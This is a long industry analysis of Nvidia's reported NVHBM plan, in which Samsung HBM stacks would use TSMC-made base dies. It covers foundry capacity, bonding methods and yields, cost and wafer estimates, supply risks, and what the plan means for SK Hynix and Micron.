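For now, most of Samsung's HBM business stays as it is. HBM4 sales more than tripled from the second quarter to the third and reached about 60% of Samsung's HBM sales, according to Edaily's (이데일리) *2027년 HBM 공급물량, 목표가격 협상 완료돼 솔드아웃* (2026). All of this HBM4 uses Samsung's own 4nm base dies, and so will standard HBM4E, which should follow in the first half of 2027.

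The foundry also has other work. In September, Park reported that the foundry's advanced lines were running close to full capacity, helped by orders for HBM4 base dies. In October, Samsung told investors that demand for its processes of 8nm and below exceeded capacity, and that it expected utilisation above 100% of rated capacity. It expects to win more than twice as many 2nm projects in 2026 as in 2025, and has agreed with some customers to develop test chips for its future 1.4nm process.

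Losing the NVHBM base dies would therefore not leave the foundry's production lines idle. The foundry might even benefit if the capacity goes to outside customers who pay more than Samsung's memory business does. Their orders would also improve the foundry's reputation more than internal orders would, because outside customers could choose another foundry.

Part of this demand may be temporary. Joseph Chen describes Samsung's foundry as taking overflow orders from a market that has run out of leading-edge capacity. Some of its new customers might return to TSMC once TSMC has more capacity, while Samsung's memory business would probably have stayed a customer. The number of 2nm projects is also an imperfect measure of demand, since a project can be a large processor or a small chip that never sells well.

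### What the foundry's yields and results suggest

Samsung said in October that its 4nm HBM4 base dies had reached the highest yield in the foundry's history, even though mass production had only recently begun. Poor yields on that process therefore probably did not force Samsung to turn to TSMC. But Samsung did not publish the figure, and high yields are easier to reach on base dies because they are small.

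A simple model shows how much size matters. If defects fall randomly on a wafer, the share of working dies is

yield = e^(−die area × defects per unit of area)

With 0.2 defects per square centimetre, 76% of 1.4-square-centimetre base dies would work, but only 25% of 7-square-centimetre processors. Real processors have higher yields than this because they often have spare circuits that can replace faulty ones. Still, a track record with base dies is weak evidence about the yield of large AI chips, and no evidence about yield at 2nm.

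In October 2026, Samsung said that its foundry's earnings had continued to recover as sales of advanced processes grew. A year earlier, it had reported record foundry orders, mainly for 2nm, and a sharp fall in losses, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics* (2025). Samsung does not publish the foundry's profit, but Kwon Seo-a reports that analysts estimate both the foundry and System LSI are still losing money.

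The headline of Ko's (고, 2026) *메모리 홀로 110조···삼성전자 107조 영업익의 그림자* puts memory's operating profit for the quarter at 110 trillion won, while the whole chip division earned 106.5 trillion. The difference implies that the other chip businesses lost about 3.5 trillion won. That would be more than half their revenue, so the rounded headline figure probably overstates the loss.

The foundry's losses support both interpretations. A foundry that loses money needs all the profitable work it can get, and orders from the memory business are the easiest to win. But Samsung as a whole makes nearly all its money from memory, so it has good reason to put a memory customer's wishes first, even if that hurts the foundry.

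Through 2027, the evidence fits a limited concession better than a serious setback. The base die is probably a small part of the stack's value, the foundry's advanced lines are full, and Samsung still uses its own base dies in standard HBM4 and HBM4E. The setback would become serious if Nvidia made NVHBM the main memory for its GPUs and kept TSMC for the next generation. Samsung's 2nm base die for HBM5 will therefore be a better test of its in-house model than NVHBM.

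## How a Samsung memory stack with a TSMC base die would be made

If Samsung uses a base die from TSMC, the two companies will have to split production, which Samsung handles alone for HBM4. Neither has described how they would do this. The closest precedent is SK Hynix's HBM4, which already has a TSMC base die. Under a plan Asia Business Daily described in 2024, TSMC makes the base die's transistors, TSVs and wiring. SK Hynix tests the wafers, then assembles and tests the stacks. The newspaper expected a 7nm process, but SemiAnalysis later reported 12nm, so other details may also have changed.

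| Step | Who would probably do it | Basis for NVHBM |
|---|---|---|
| Design the base die | Nvidia and the memory makers | Documented by Nvidia, except for the exact division |
| Make the wafers | TSMC | The October report |
| Test the wafers | Samsung | Inferred from SK Hynix |
| Thin the wafers and add contacts | Samsung, perhaps TSMC | Inferred, with little evidence |
| Stack and bond the core dies | Samsung | Inferred from SK Hynix |
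| Test the stacks | Samsung | Inferred from SK Hynix |
| Mount the stacks beside the processor | TSMC | Inferred from current practice |

### From the design to a tested wafer

Nvidia says it designs and validates the NVHBM base die with the memory makers. Samsung would at least have to tell Nvidia where its TSVs are, how much time its DRAM needs between commands and how much power the core dies draw. This information is sensitive. Patel and colleagues say TSV layout is proprietary and one of the main differences between suppliers, partly because refreshes draw a lot of power and the TSVs have to carry it up the stack. In HBM3E, SK Hynix fitted almost six times as many power TSVs as before and cut the voltage lost on one supply line by up to 75%.

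TSMC would build the transistors on the front of a silicon wafer, etch deep holes for the TSVs, fill them with metal and add the wiring. The holes stop partway through the wafer, so someone then has to grind down the back until the metal shows. A temporary carrier wafer supports the thinned wafer during this work. The wafer also needs contacts for the interposer on one side and for the core dies on the other.

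It is unclear who would do this finishing work. Kyung Hee-kwon, a researcher at the Korea Institute for Industrial Economics & Trade, told Asia Business Daily in 2024 that TSMC would probably handle the base die and the parts that need precise packaging work. That could include the contacts. If Samsung did the finishing, it would at least control the surface it bonds its own dies to.

The wafer test comes before stacking because a faulty base die would waste every core die on top of it. Needles touch each die's contacts to supply power and test signals. With the 450 dies per wafer and 80% yield assumed earlier, the test would reject 90 dies. HBM makers usually stack core dies while the base dies are still part of the wafer, so TSMC would probably ship whole wafers to Samsung. Samsung's machines would then skip the rejected positions.

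### Three ways to bond the core dies

Samsung and Micron have used thermocompression bonding with a non-conductive film, or TC-NCF, according to TrendForce. Each core die has tiny solder-tipped bumps on its underside, with a film of insulating glue around them. For each layer, a machine places a die, then presses and heats it until the solder joins the contacts below and the glue hardens. Samsung says its advanced version controls temperature and pressure more precisely, which leaves fewer voids and other defects.

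SK Hynix uses mass reflow with moulded underfill, or MR-MUF. It heats a whole batch of stacks to melt all the solder joints at once, then fills the gaps with a liquid moulding compound in a single step. Patel and colleagues consider this method much faster than TC-NCF and better at removing heat. But it doesn't press the dies flat while the joints form, so SK Hynix had to find other ways to stop thin dies from bending. However, the force of pressing can damage the bumps.

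The third method, hybrid copper bonding, uses no bumps. The manufacturer polishes both surfaces until they are almost perfectly flat and joins the copper contacts directly. This makes the stack shorter and helps it conduct heat, but Samsung warns that even microscopic particles or vibrations can spoil the bond.

In 2024, Samsung considered hybrid bonding essential for stacks of 16 or more core dies. Patel and colleagues disagreed a year later, arguing that JEDEC had made bumps workable at 16 layers by raising the permitted stack height from 720 to 775 micrometres. TrendForce later gave 16-layer HBM4E as the earliest likely use of hybrid bonding and mentioned observers who expect a longer delay. SamMobile (2026) reported in February that Samsung would receive equipment for a hybrid bonding line in March and had brought production forward at Nvidia's request.

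Nobody has said which method Samsung would use for NVHBM, or how many layers the stack would have. The HBM4E samples that Samsung began shipping in May have 12 core dies (Samsung, 2026). A 12-layer NVHBM stack could use the existing film method, which would leave Samsung with one less new process to introduce along with the new base die.

### The finished stack returns to TSMC

After bonding, Samsung would cut the wafer into stacks and test each one at its operating speed. It would then send the ones that pass to the company that packages the processor. In Chen's September description of SK Hynix's NVHBM, that company is TSMC, so the base die returns to the company that made it.

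An XPU designer could choose another packager. Ahmad, DC and colleagues call Intel's EMIB-T the most credible alternative to CoWoS for large AI packages (*EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects*, 2026). EMIB-T uses small silicon bridges instead of a full silicon interposer.

Custom HBM can also make this step easier. At a packaging conference in 2026, Marvell showed a design whose signals travel 1.5 millimetres between the stack and the processor instead of 6.5. It carries 4.1 terabytes per second over 1,024 channels at 32 gigabits per second each. The design uses an organic interposer, which costs less than a silicon one. Nvidia has not said whether NVHBM could use a cheaper interposer.

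### What the base die has to match

The contacts on the base die must have the same positions and spacing as those on Samsung's core dies. Patel and colleagues put the spacing of TSVs at about 40 micrometres, which allows 625 contacts per square millimetre in a regular grid. The bonding machine has to place each die to within a few micrometres or better. Slides in IEEE's *Advanced Packaging in the era of HPC* (2024) show that, for stacked logic chips, Samsung had 25-micrometre spacing ready for production with thermocompression bonding and had verified 3-micrometre spacing with hybrid bonding. HBM does not need contacts that dense.

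Stacks with more dies are harder to keep flat. A stack with 16 core dies and a base die has to fit 17 chips into 775 micrometres, which leaves about 46 micrometres for each chip and its joint, roughly half the thickness of a sheet of paper. Silicon this thin bends easily, and the many metal layers on a logic chip pull on it. A TSMC die would probably bend differently from Samsung's own 4nm die, so Samsung would have to adjust its bonding temperatures and pressures. Slight tilts that are harmless in one layer can also add up until a joint higher in the stack fails.

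Thermal expansion should be less of a problem than Chen suggests. Chen argues that the base die and processor expand more similarly when both are made with TSMC's advanced logic process than when the memory maker uses its own process for the base die. But all of these chips are mostly silicon, whichever company makes them. A 10-millimetre piece of silicon grows by about 5 micrometres when heated by 200°C, while the same length of copper grows by about 34. The stress therefore comes mainly from the metal, glue and moulding compound around the silicon, and from the package underneath. TSMC's process still matters because it determines how much metal the die contains and where.

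Heat is the harder problem, since most of it must travel from the base die up through every core die to reach the cooler. Ahmad and colleagues report a Samsung study of a package with two GPU dies and eight HBM stacks. At normal base-die power, heat from the GPUs accounted for 13% of the HBM's total thermal resistance, a measure of how much the memory warms for each watt. When the base die used three times as much power, that share fell to 5%. With a higher-power base die, cooling the stack therefore matters more than shielding it from the GPUs.

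Hybrid bonding would help with heat, though less than Samsung's main claim implies. Samsung claims more than 20% lower thermal resistance than with thermocompression bonding, according to Digital Today. In Samsung's study, the reduction was about 19% for the stack alone, but only 7.7% with liquid cooling and 3.5% with air cooling once the rest of the system was included.

Bump design offers another way to remove heat. In its 12-layer HBM3E, Samsung used small bumps for signals and larger ones where it needed to conduct heat. To do this well for NVHBM, Samsung would have to know where Nvidia's controller and link get hottest, and TSMC's die would need matching contacts in those places.

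### What a failed bond costs

The following figures are an illustration, not Samsung's actual yields. Suppose each bond succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the whole stack. The share of good stacks is then:

12 core dies: 0.99¹² ≈ 88.6%

16 core dies: 0.99¹⁶ ≈ 85.1%

Patel and colleagues use the same model, although their 87% result for 12 layers is slightly too low. They also point out that real yields fall faster in taller stacks because small defects accumulate, so the 16-layer figure is probably optimistic.

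Every failed stack also destroys a good base die. To make 100 good stacks, Samsung would need about 113 base dies if the stacks have 12 layers and 117 if they have 16. The table shows how much the extra base dies would add to the cost of each good stack. The prices are the ones assumed earlier, which are $43 for a base die from Samsung's foundry, $56 for one from TSMC and $110 for a more expensive TSMC die.

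| Cost of one base die | Added cost per good 12-layer stack | Added cost per good 16-layer stack |
|---|---|---|
| $43 | $5.50 | $7.50 |
| $56 | $7.20 | $9.80 |
| $110 | $14.10 | $19.20 |

Replacing the $43 base die with the $56 one adds $13 to the price of the die and less than $2 to the cost of failures in a 12-layer stack. Bonding quality has a larger effect on the cost of failures. If the success rate per bond fell from 99% to 98%, only 78% of 12-layer stacks would work, and the cost of wasted $56 dies would rise from about $7 to $15 per good stack. The success rate could fall this much at first with a new base die, while Samsung's engineers learned how to bond to it.

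If each core die costs $15 to make, a failed 12-layer stack wastes $180 of DRAM and a $56 base die. Because the core dies are the larger loss, Samsung has a strong reason to improve its bonding whichever foundry makes the base die.

### Who pays for a failed stack

The terms for NVHBM and for SK Hynix's TSMC base dies do not appear to be public. The test before stacking is the natural place to divide responsibility, because Samsung's bonding cannot have damaged a base die that fails there. But TSMC would not necessarily refund that die. Foundries commonly sell whole wafers and guarantee only that measurements on test structures stay within agreed limits, so the buyer bears the ordinary risk that some dies don't work.

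Who bears the bonding losses after that test depends on who buys the base dies. If Samsung buys them, it would probably bear the losses itself, as it does now. If Nvidia buys them and supplies them to Samsung, each bonding failure would destroy a base die that Nvidia owns, so their contract would need to set a permitted loss rate. Suppose it allowed 13 extra base dies per 100 good stacks, about the number needed for 12-layer stacks if 99% of bonds succeed. If only 98% succeeded, Samsung would use 27 extra. If it had to pay for the 14 above the limit at $56 each, its cost would rise by about $8 per good stack.

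It is harder to settle who pays for faults that the first test misses. A base die might pass and then fail only when the stack runs hot. A replacement die from TSMC would be worth $56, but Samsung would also have lost the $180 of DRAM. The losses grow after packaging, because one bad stack can spoil a processor and seven good stacks. At the assumed $600 each, the eight stacks alone would be worth $4,800. TSMC and the memory makers already face this packaging problem whenever TSMC mounts HBM beside a processor, so they must have some way of handling it, but the terms are not public either.

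### Tracing a fault among three companies

Failures also appear after delivery. Patel and colleagues, citing data from large cloud companies, write that HBM is the leading cause of GPU failures. If an NVHBM stack starts returning wrong data on one channel when it gets hot, the cause could be weak DRAM cells or a cracked joint, which would be Samsung's responsibility. It could also be a slow circuit made by TSMC, or a controller setting from Nvidia that leaves the DRAM too little time.

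Engineers would first look at the pattern of errors. Errors confined to one bank suggest a fault in a core die, while errors on the same wire in every bank suggest a fault in a joint, a TSV or the base die. Engineers could then send test data from the XPU to the base die and back without using the DRAM. If the errors persist, the core dies are not the cause. If the errors disappear when the controller waits longer between commands, either the DRAM is too slow or the controller's original wait was too short, and Samsung and Nvidia would have to check which of them departed from the agreed timing. As a last resort, engineers can cut the stack open, but that destroys the evidence other tests would need.

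NVHBM makes some of the testing harder for Samsung. In standard HBM, a test machine can act as the memory controller and send its own row and column commands to the core dies. NVHBM puts Nvidia's controller between the two, so Samsung would need either a test mode that bypasses the controller or enough information from Nvidia to interpret the controller's error records. Nvidia has published neither, although memory makers would need something similar to test their stacks before shipping them.

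### Keeping TSMC's data from Samsung's foundry

How much of TSMC's confidential information Samsung needs depends on who completes the layout of the base die. That work requires TSMC's design kit, which contains the layout rules and detailed transistor models. If Nvidia does the whole layout, Samsung's memory engineers could work with much less, mainly the positions of the contacts, the thickness of the die, a map of its heat and instructions for testing it. If Samsung designs part of the base die, some of its engineers would also need the kit.

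Customers usually sign confidentiality agreements before they receive such a kit. TSMC could also require Samsung to list the engineers with access, use separate computers and make those engineers wait before moving to Samsung's foundry. It is unknown whether TSMC has done so.

Test results would be more sensitive than the finished wafers themselves, because anyone can already buy a product with a TSMC 3nm chip and examine it under a microscope. If Samsung tests the wafers, as SK Hynix does in the 2024 plan, it would see how many dies fail and where they are on the wafer. That would give it a good estimate of TSMC's yield, which would help Samsung's foundry compete for customers. TSMC could test the wafers itself, but if it shipped them with maps of the bad dies, Samsung could work out the yield from those. TSMC could hide the yield by cutting the wafers apart and shipping only the good dies,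 but Samsung would then have to change how it builds the stacks.

Samsung would also be giving its confidential TSV layout and DRAM timing to Nvidia, which buys memory from SK Hynix and Micron too. Some of this information would reach TSMC through the base-die design. If TSMC starts making 3D DRAM, as Seo reports it is considering, Samsung would want the same kind of separation inside TSMC.

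## TSMC's 3nm capacity, Samsung's reserve plan and TSMC's gain

Under the reported plan, Samsung needs 3nm wafers from TSMC to build NVHBM, and TSMC has been short of them all year. The shortage gives Samsung a reason to keep its own foundry in reserve and limits how much TSMC can earn from the base dies.

### How full the 3nm lines are

TSMC does not publish how full each of its processes is, but it has left little doubt that 3nm capacity is in short supply. It used to stop adding capacity to a process once the process reached its target. In April 2026 it made an exception for 3nm, and its chief executive, C.C. Wei, listed HBM base dies among the products behind the demand, according to the transcript of the *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). Wei named no customers, but TSMC was evidently planning 3nm capacity for base dies six months before the October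 report.

On 15 October, three days before that report, TSMC told investors that demand exceeded supply even after it checked its customers' finances, data centre construction and electricity. It expected supply to be even tighter in 2027, Park Ji-eun (박지은, 2026) reports in *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*. Customers tend to ask for more than they need in a shortage, and TSMC allows for this. Wei joked in July that every customer tells the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, TSMC, 2026).

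The 3nm share of wafer revenue has risen every quarter this year. The October figures are from a Chinese transcript in Wallstreetcn's *台积电法说会* (2026). The last column assumes that 85% of TSMC's revenue comes from wafers and the rest from packaging and other services.

| Quarter of 2026 | TSMC's revenue | 3nm share of wafer revenue | Estimated 3nm revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $35.9 billion | 25% | $7.6 billion |
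| Second | $40.2 billion | 30% | $10.3 billion |
| Third | $46.7 billion | 33% | $13.1 billion |

By this estimate, 3nm revenue grew by about 70% in two quarters. Higher prices may explain part of the growth, but TSMC has also been converting 5nm equipment to 3nm.

New factories will take longer to help. TSMC plans to start 3nm production at a new plant in Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027 and at its second Arizona plant in the third quarter of that year. Its second plant in Japan should follow in 2028. In October, TSMC added another Tainan plant to its plans, due in the first half of 2028. If NVHBM reaches volume production in 2027, it will arrive when TSMC expects the worst shortage so far.

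Nvidia and Apple take most of TSMC's advanced capacity, according to supply chain sources cited by Monica Chen (2026) in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*. Amazon's Annapurna Labs, the first NVHBM partner, recently obtained more 3nm capacity for its AI chips. Makers of phone, car and other chips also use the 3nm process.

TSMC says it does not favour any customer, but it plans capacity with customers years in advance, so it matters whose allocation the base dies come from. Nvidia has long planned capacity with TSMC, whereas Samsung's memory business would be a newcomer. The easiest solution would be for Nvidia to use part of its own allocation, which would leave it fewer 3nm wafers for its other chips.

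### How many wafers NVHBM would need

Nobody has published the size of an NVHBM base die. The earlier cost estimates assumed 140 square millimetres, and a square die 11 millimetres wide would measure 121. The usual formula for the number of dies on a round wafer, which allows for incomplete dies at the edge, is:

dies per wafer ≈ π × (d ÷ 2)² ÷ A − π × d ÷ √(2 × A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter, 300 millimetres, and A is the area of the die. The table shows how many wafers it would take to make 10 million finished stacks a year, assuming, as before, that 80% of base dies work and 99% of bonds succeed in a 12-layer stack.

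| | 121 mm² base die | 140 mm² base die |
|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 520 | 450 |
| Wafers needed if nothing fails | 19,200 | 22,200 |
| Wafers needed with 80% of base dies working | 24,000 | 27,800 |
| Wafers needed after failed stacks as well | 27,100 | 31,300 |

TSMC does not publish its 3nm output in wafers, but its revenue allows a rough estimate. At $20,000 per wafer, $13.1 billion a quarter corresponds to about 2.6 million wafers a year. The 31,300 wafers would be 1.2% of that. If the average price is $30,000, TSMC makes fewer wafers and the share rises to 1.8%.

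The assumed figure of 10 million stacks covers only Samsung. If SK Hynix and Micron together sold another 20 million, TSMC would have to supply about 94,000 wafers, or 3.6% of its estimated 3nm output. It could probably do so, especially with new plants opening, but some other customer would have to wait.

The demand looks much larger from the point of view of a company designing an XPU. Eight base dies of 140 square millimetres add up to 1,120 square millimetres of silicon. That is more than a single large compute die, which might measure 800. Suppose an XPU has one compute die of that size, also made on TSMC's 3nm process, and ignore faulty dies. By the formula above, one wafer holds about 64 compute dies, so it is enough for 64 XPUs if their base dies come from elsewhere. If the base dies must come from the same supply of wafers, each wafer is enough for only about 30:

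1 ÷ (1 ÷ 64 + 8 ÷ 450) ≈ 30

Even if each of the 30 were 30% faster, as Nvidia claims, they would only match 39 ordinary XPUs. When 3nm wafers are the only thing in short supply, a buyer would get more computing from standard HBM with base dies made on another process.

The result changes if packaging or HBM runs out before 3nm wafers. NVHBM then makes sense because it gets more performance out of each package and each stack. Wei said in July that TSMC's packaging is also so tight that it limits customers' growth. Samsung has sold all its HBM for 2027. The conflict over 3nm wafers also disappears if the compute die moves to TSMC's 2nm process, although that is in short supply too.

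### What Samsung's reserve would require

Reuters attributes the reserve plan to a single unnamed source, so the plan has weaker support than the rest of the October report. Only Huang mentions Samsung's 2nm process.

Samsung's foundry would need free capacity when TSMC has none. This is doubtful, because the AI boom is filling both companies' factories and Samsung already has more demand for its advanced processes than it can meet. The quantities would be manageable, though. Ten million stacks need about 2,600 TSMC wafers a month, so if TSMC fell short by a fifth, Samsung would have to replace about 520 wafers a month. If only half of Samsung's 2nm base dies worked instead of 80%, it would need about 830, assuming the die stayed the same size.

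Nvidia would also have to agree and provide a version of its controller and PHY for Samsung's process. It might be reluctant to pay for a design it hopes never to use. Samsung could offer to pay, since the reserve would let it sell more memory.

More base dies would help only if the other parts were available. If packaging is the bottleneck, additional stacks would sit unused. But if XPU designers are short of 3nm wafers, the reserve would be more useful than its size suggests, because every base die Samsung made would free TSMC capacity for compute dies. In that case, using Samsung's foundry from the start, rather than only in an emergency, would make sense.

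Timing is a bigger problem. Wei told analysts in July that changing foundries takes about five years, from learning the technology and making test chips to full production. TSMC benefits when customers believe this. Samsung would also have a head start, because it knows its own process and is already preparing 2nm base dies for HBM5. The estimates below are rough, and only the last has a precedent, Samsung's HBM4.

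| Step | Months |
|---|---|
| New layout and PHY for Samsung's 2nm process | 6–12 |
| Making and measuring a test chip | 5–6 |
| Making the final base dies | 4–5 |
| Stacking and Nvidia's qualification | 6–9 |
| Total, one step after another | 21–32 |

If the work had begun in October 2026, Samsung would be ready between mid-2028 and mid-2029. Overlapping the steps would save some time. So would using Samsung's 4nm process, which already makes base dies in volume, but the controller would then take up more space and use more power. TSMC should have at least three new 3nm plants running by mid-2028, so a reserve that Samsung started only after a shortage appeared would probably come too late. If Samsung started now, the reserve could be ready for Nvidia's Feynman GPUs, which are due in 2028 and could need far more NVHBM than the first XPUs.

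TSMC also intends to leave Samsung as little business as possible. In October, Wei said the company had no intention of leaving business to others.

### Whether the reserve would undo the uniformity

Samsung's reserve plan would undo part of the benefit of a common base die. Nvidia would have two physical versions of the die instead of one, and Samsung's stacks would come in two kinds. In the earlier example with two XPUs and three suppliers, a common base die reduced the pairings of an XPU's link with a PHY version from six to two. The reserve would raise that number to four. It would also raise the pairings of an XPU with a finished stack from six to eight, which is more than if each supplier used its own process.

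Nvidia could limit the problems of having two kinds of base die by using the Samsung-made ones in only one XPU and never mixing the two kinds in one package or rack. It would then have to test only one extra pairing. It could also run both versions at the same speed to keep the memory uniform. A 2nm base die might run faster or cooler than the 3nm one, but Nvidia would have to give up the extra speed.

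The reserve requires extra validation, so it is worthwhile only if Nvidia expects a serious shortage of base dies.

### What TSMC would earn

At $20,000 per wafer, the 31,300 wafers needed for Samsung's 10 million stacks would bring TSMC about $630 million a year. That is less than 0.4% of TSMC's 2026 revenue, which should come to about $176 billion if the fourth quarter matches the middle of the company's forecast. Base dies for 30 million stacks from all three suppliers would bring in $1.9 billion, or about 1%.

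Even these figures overstate TSMC's gain while its 3nm lines are full, because each wafer of base dies displaces one that TSMC would have sold to someone else. Until TSMC has spare capacity, it gains only if base dies earn it more than the wafers they replace.

The base dies could be more valuable to TSMC later. A new process is expensive at first, and TSMC's gross margin fell in the third quarter because it was shipping more 2nm chips, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026). TSMC said in April that a process generally earns very high margins once it has written off the equipment. Its 3nm lines began production in late 2022, and as processors move to 2nm and beyond, base dies could help keep those lines busy in their most profitable years.

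### Processor, base die and packaging

For an XPU with NVHBM, TSMC could make the compute die and the base dies, then use CoWoS to mount everything on an interposer. The core dies would be the only large pieces of silicon made in another company's factories.

Packaging is already a much bigger business for TSMC than NVHBM base dies would be. It brought in slightly more than 10% of revenue in 2025, and TSMC expected a share in the low teens for 2026, according to a summary of its January call in Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*. The 2026 share would be more than $20 billion. TSMC seems relaxed about competition in packaging. When an analyst asked in July about Intel's rival method, EMIB-T, Wei welcomed it because more packaging capacity elsewhere would let TSMC sell more wafers.

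The base die protects this wafer business. Suppose a cloud company moves an XPU that uses standard HBM from TSMC to Samsung's foundry and has Intel package it. TSMC might lose the whole product. If the XPU used NVHBM instead, it would still need eight base dies from TSMC, which together take up more silicon than the compute die.

Samsung and Micron made their own HBM4 base dies, so TSMC did not get the temporary monopoly on base dies from HBM4 onwards that Asia Business Daily predicted in 2024. The reported arrangement would give TSMC a monopoly on NVHBM base dies, but only because Nvidia wants it. Nvidia owns the controller design and could choose another foundry for the next generation.

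TSMC's bargaining power is growing. Supply chain sources thought the most important thing about its October call was how openly it now asserts that power, according to Monica Chen's *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (2026). Wei has ruled out sudden four- or fivefold price increases because customers would not survive them, but TSMC could still impose smaller ones. A memory maker with no other approved source of base dies would find it hard to refuse them.

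### Concentration in Taiwan

Samsung can now make a complete HBM4 stack in South Korea. An NVHBM stack would probably begin as a TSMC wafer in Taiwan, go to Samsung for stacking and return to Taiwan for packaging. TSMC's first 3nm production outside Taiwan is not due until the third quarter of 2027. An earthquake, a blockade or a long power failure in Taiwan could therefore stop the supply of base dies to all three memory makers. The added risk is greatest for companies that have their processors made and packaged outside Taiwan, because other companies already depend on the island.

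Energy is one of the weak points. In April, after the conflict in the Middle East disrupted markets, TSMC told investors that Taiwan had secured enough liquefied natural gas to last through at least May and was looking for more. TSMC expected no near-term disruption to its operations, but Taiwan is vulnerable to a long interruption because its gas supply covers only weeks or months.

A stockpile would be a cheap remedy. Enough base dies for half a year of Samsung's assumed production would cost a little over $300 million, and Samsung could store them in South Korea as wafers. But the stockpile would take about 15,700 wafers from a process that is already sold out, and it would become worthless if Nvidia changed the design.

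TSMC is slowly expanding outside Taiwan. It now plans to invest $265 billion in Arizona, including packaging plants, and in October it was studying sites in Texas. But it is building 13 advanced factories and packaging plants in Taiwan, compared with five or six abroad. Making the base dies in Arizona would reduce the risk of relying on Taiwan, but they would still have to cross the Pacific unless Samsung stacked them in the United States.

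### The report that TSMC might make 3D DRAM

In November, the American technology outlet The Information reported that TSMC had recently begun drawing up plans to make 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request. It also reported that the memory shortage had driven Nvidia and Apple to look for more suppliers, according to Parekh (2026), who quotes the article in the newsletter *AI: TSMC, the ‘Fed of AI’, Eyes Memory*. The Information cited two people with direct knowledge of the matter, according to TechNode's *TSMC reaffirms logic foundry focus after report on 3D DRAM plans* (2026).

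HBM stacks finished DRAM chips, while 3D DRAM builds memory cells in layers within a single chip so each chip holds more data. A future HBM stack could use 3D DRAM chips as its core dies.

TSMC answered that it focuses on its core business as a "dedicated IC foundry" and wants to remain a supplier to the logic chip industry. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC denies exploring 3D DRAM at Nvidia's request* treats this as a denial. The statement makes a large memory business seem unlikely, but it does not rule out that TSMC drew up such plans, since a company can study a product without changing its main business.

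Industry figures in Taiwan think TSMC is unlikely to start making DRAM on a large scale in the near term, according to Hsiao's *TSMC reaffirms foundry focus after report of 3D DRAM plans for Nvidia* (2026). Tom's Hardware notes that 3D DRAM is still years from the market and that the memory business is prone to boom and bust. TSMC's experience of mass-producing DRAM, which Seo mentions, is about 30 years old and would help little with a new kind of memory cell.

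TSMC would also need a factory to make the chips. Wei said in April that a foundry takes two to three years to build a factory and another one to two to begin mass production, according to Focus Taiwan. Even if the technology were ready and TSMC decided to build today, production would start between late 2029 and late 2031. Samsung expects the current memory shortage to last through 2028, so the new supply would probably arrive too late to relieve it.

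The profits in memory are still a reason to take the report seriously. In July Wei said he was "really jealous" of a memory company's 86% gross margin, when TSMC's was 68%. Nvidia might also benefit even if nothing is produced, because a credible plan for a fourth large DRAM supplier could help it negotiate with the other three. This is speculation, but it would explain why Nvidia might ask TSMC for plans that take so long to carry out.

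## What it means for SK Hynix and Micron

SK Hynix already buys base dies from TSMC and Micron is about to, so Nvidia's reported request would be a smaller change for them than for Samsung. But unlike Samsung, both still have to move their HBM core dies to 1c DRAM. Both had also been planning to sell custom base dies of their own.

### SK Hynix's base dies from TSMC

Under the 2024 agreement, SK Hynix would use a TSMC logic process for HBM4's base die, and the two companies would make SK Hynix's memory work better with CoWoS packaging, according to TweakTown's *SK hynix and TSMC to work together with HBM4*.

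The press then repeatedly expected a more advanced process than SK Hynix used. In November 2024, Asia Business Daily expected 7nm. Days later, the Korea Economic Daily reported that SK Hynix had switched from 5nm to 3nm because major customers wanted more advanced memory, and that it would ship the resulting HBM4 to Nvidia in the second half of 2025 (TrendForce, *SK Hynix’s HBM4 to Use TSMC’s 3nm Base Die*, 2024). Nomad76's summary of the same report, *SK Hynix Shifts to 3nm Process for Its HBM4 Base Die*, adds that general-purpose HBM4 would stay on 12nm.

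Only the 12nm part came true. Zhang (张) writes in *时隔两年再会面，SK海力士与台积电掌门谈HBM和先进封装领域的合作* that SK Hynix's HBM4 has a 12nm-class base die and that this version goes into Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform. Nomad76 also expected the 3nm die to widen SK Hynix's lead over Samsung, which planned to use 4nm. Instead, Samsung has the more advanced base die in this generation.

Forecasts have since moved the 3nm base die to HBM4E. In August 2025, TrendForce expected Nvidia to buy standard HBM4E with 12nm base dies from SK Hynix in the first half of 2027, then custom versions with 3nm base dies from the second half. According to TrendForce, the Korea Financial Times described a similar split, with 3nm reserved for Nvidia's flagship GPUs and Google's AI chips. But in March 2026, a press report that Zhang cites said SK Hynix was still only considering 3nm, partly in response to Samsung's 4nm die.

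The failed HBM4 forecasts are a reason for caution, but 3nm is more plausible this time because TSMC now offers a 3nm base die for custom HBM4E and says base dies are among the products driving its 3nm demand.

### SK Hynix and Intel

On 31 August 2026, the South Korean newspaper Herald Business (헤럴드경제) reported in *SK하이닉스, 차세대 HBM ‘베이스 다이’ 인텔에도 맡긴다* (2026) that SK Hynix was considering Intel as a second manufacturer of base dies, perhaps as early as HBM4E. The article gives cost as the main reason. According to its industry sources, TSMC's base die for HBM4 costs three to four times as much as one of SK Hynix's core dies. The newspaper expects the cost to rise with HBM4E, and long-term contracts make it hard for SK Hynix to pass the increase on quickly.

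In a stack with 12 core dies, the base die would then account for a fifth to a quarter of what the dies cost:

3 ÷ (12 + 3) = 20%

4 ÷ (12 + 4) = 25%

If Intel charged a fifth less than TSMC, SK Hynix would save 4% to 5% of the cost of the dies, but it would have to pay for a second layout and a second PHY. The saving alone is a modest reason to add a foundry. Intel might be worth more to SK Hynix as a backup supplier, or as an alternative to cite in negotiations with TSMC.

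The reported ratio fits poorly with the $15 per core die assumed earlier. At that price, the base die would cost at least $45, and a wafer with 450 of them would cost about $20,000, the price assumed for a 3nm wafer. A 12nm wafer should be much cheaper, so either core dies cost less than $15 or the sources included more than the wafer in the cost of the base die.

SK Hynix told Herald Business that it was not considering having Intel make HBM4E base dies, which does not rule out Intel for later generations. Xu (许), in *为降低HBM成本，SK海力士被曝评估英特尔代工方案*, quotes a vaguer reply, that parts of the story about Intel were untrue. Hsiao was still repeating the story on 16 September.

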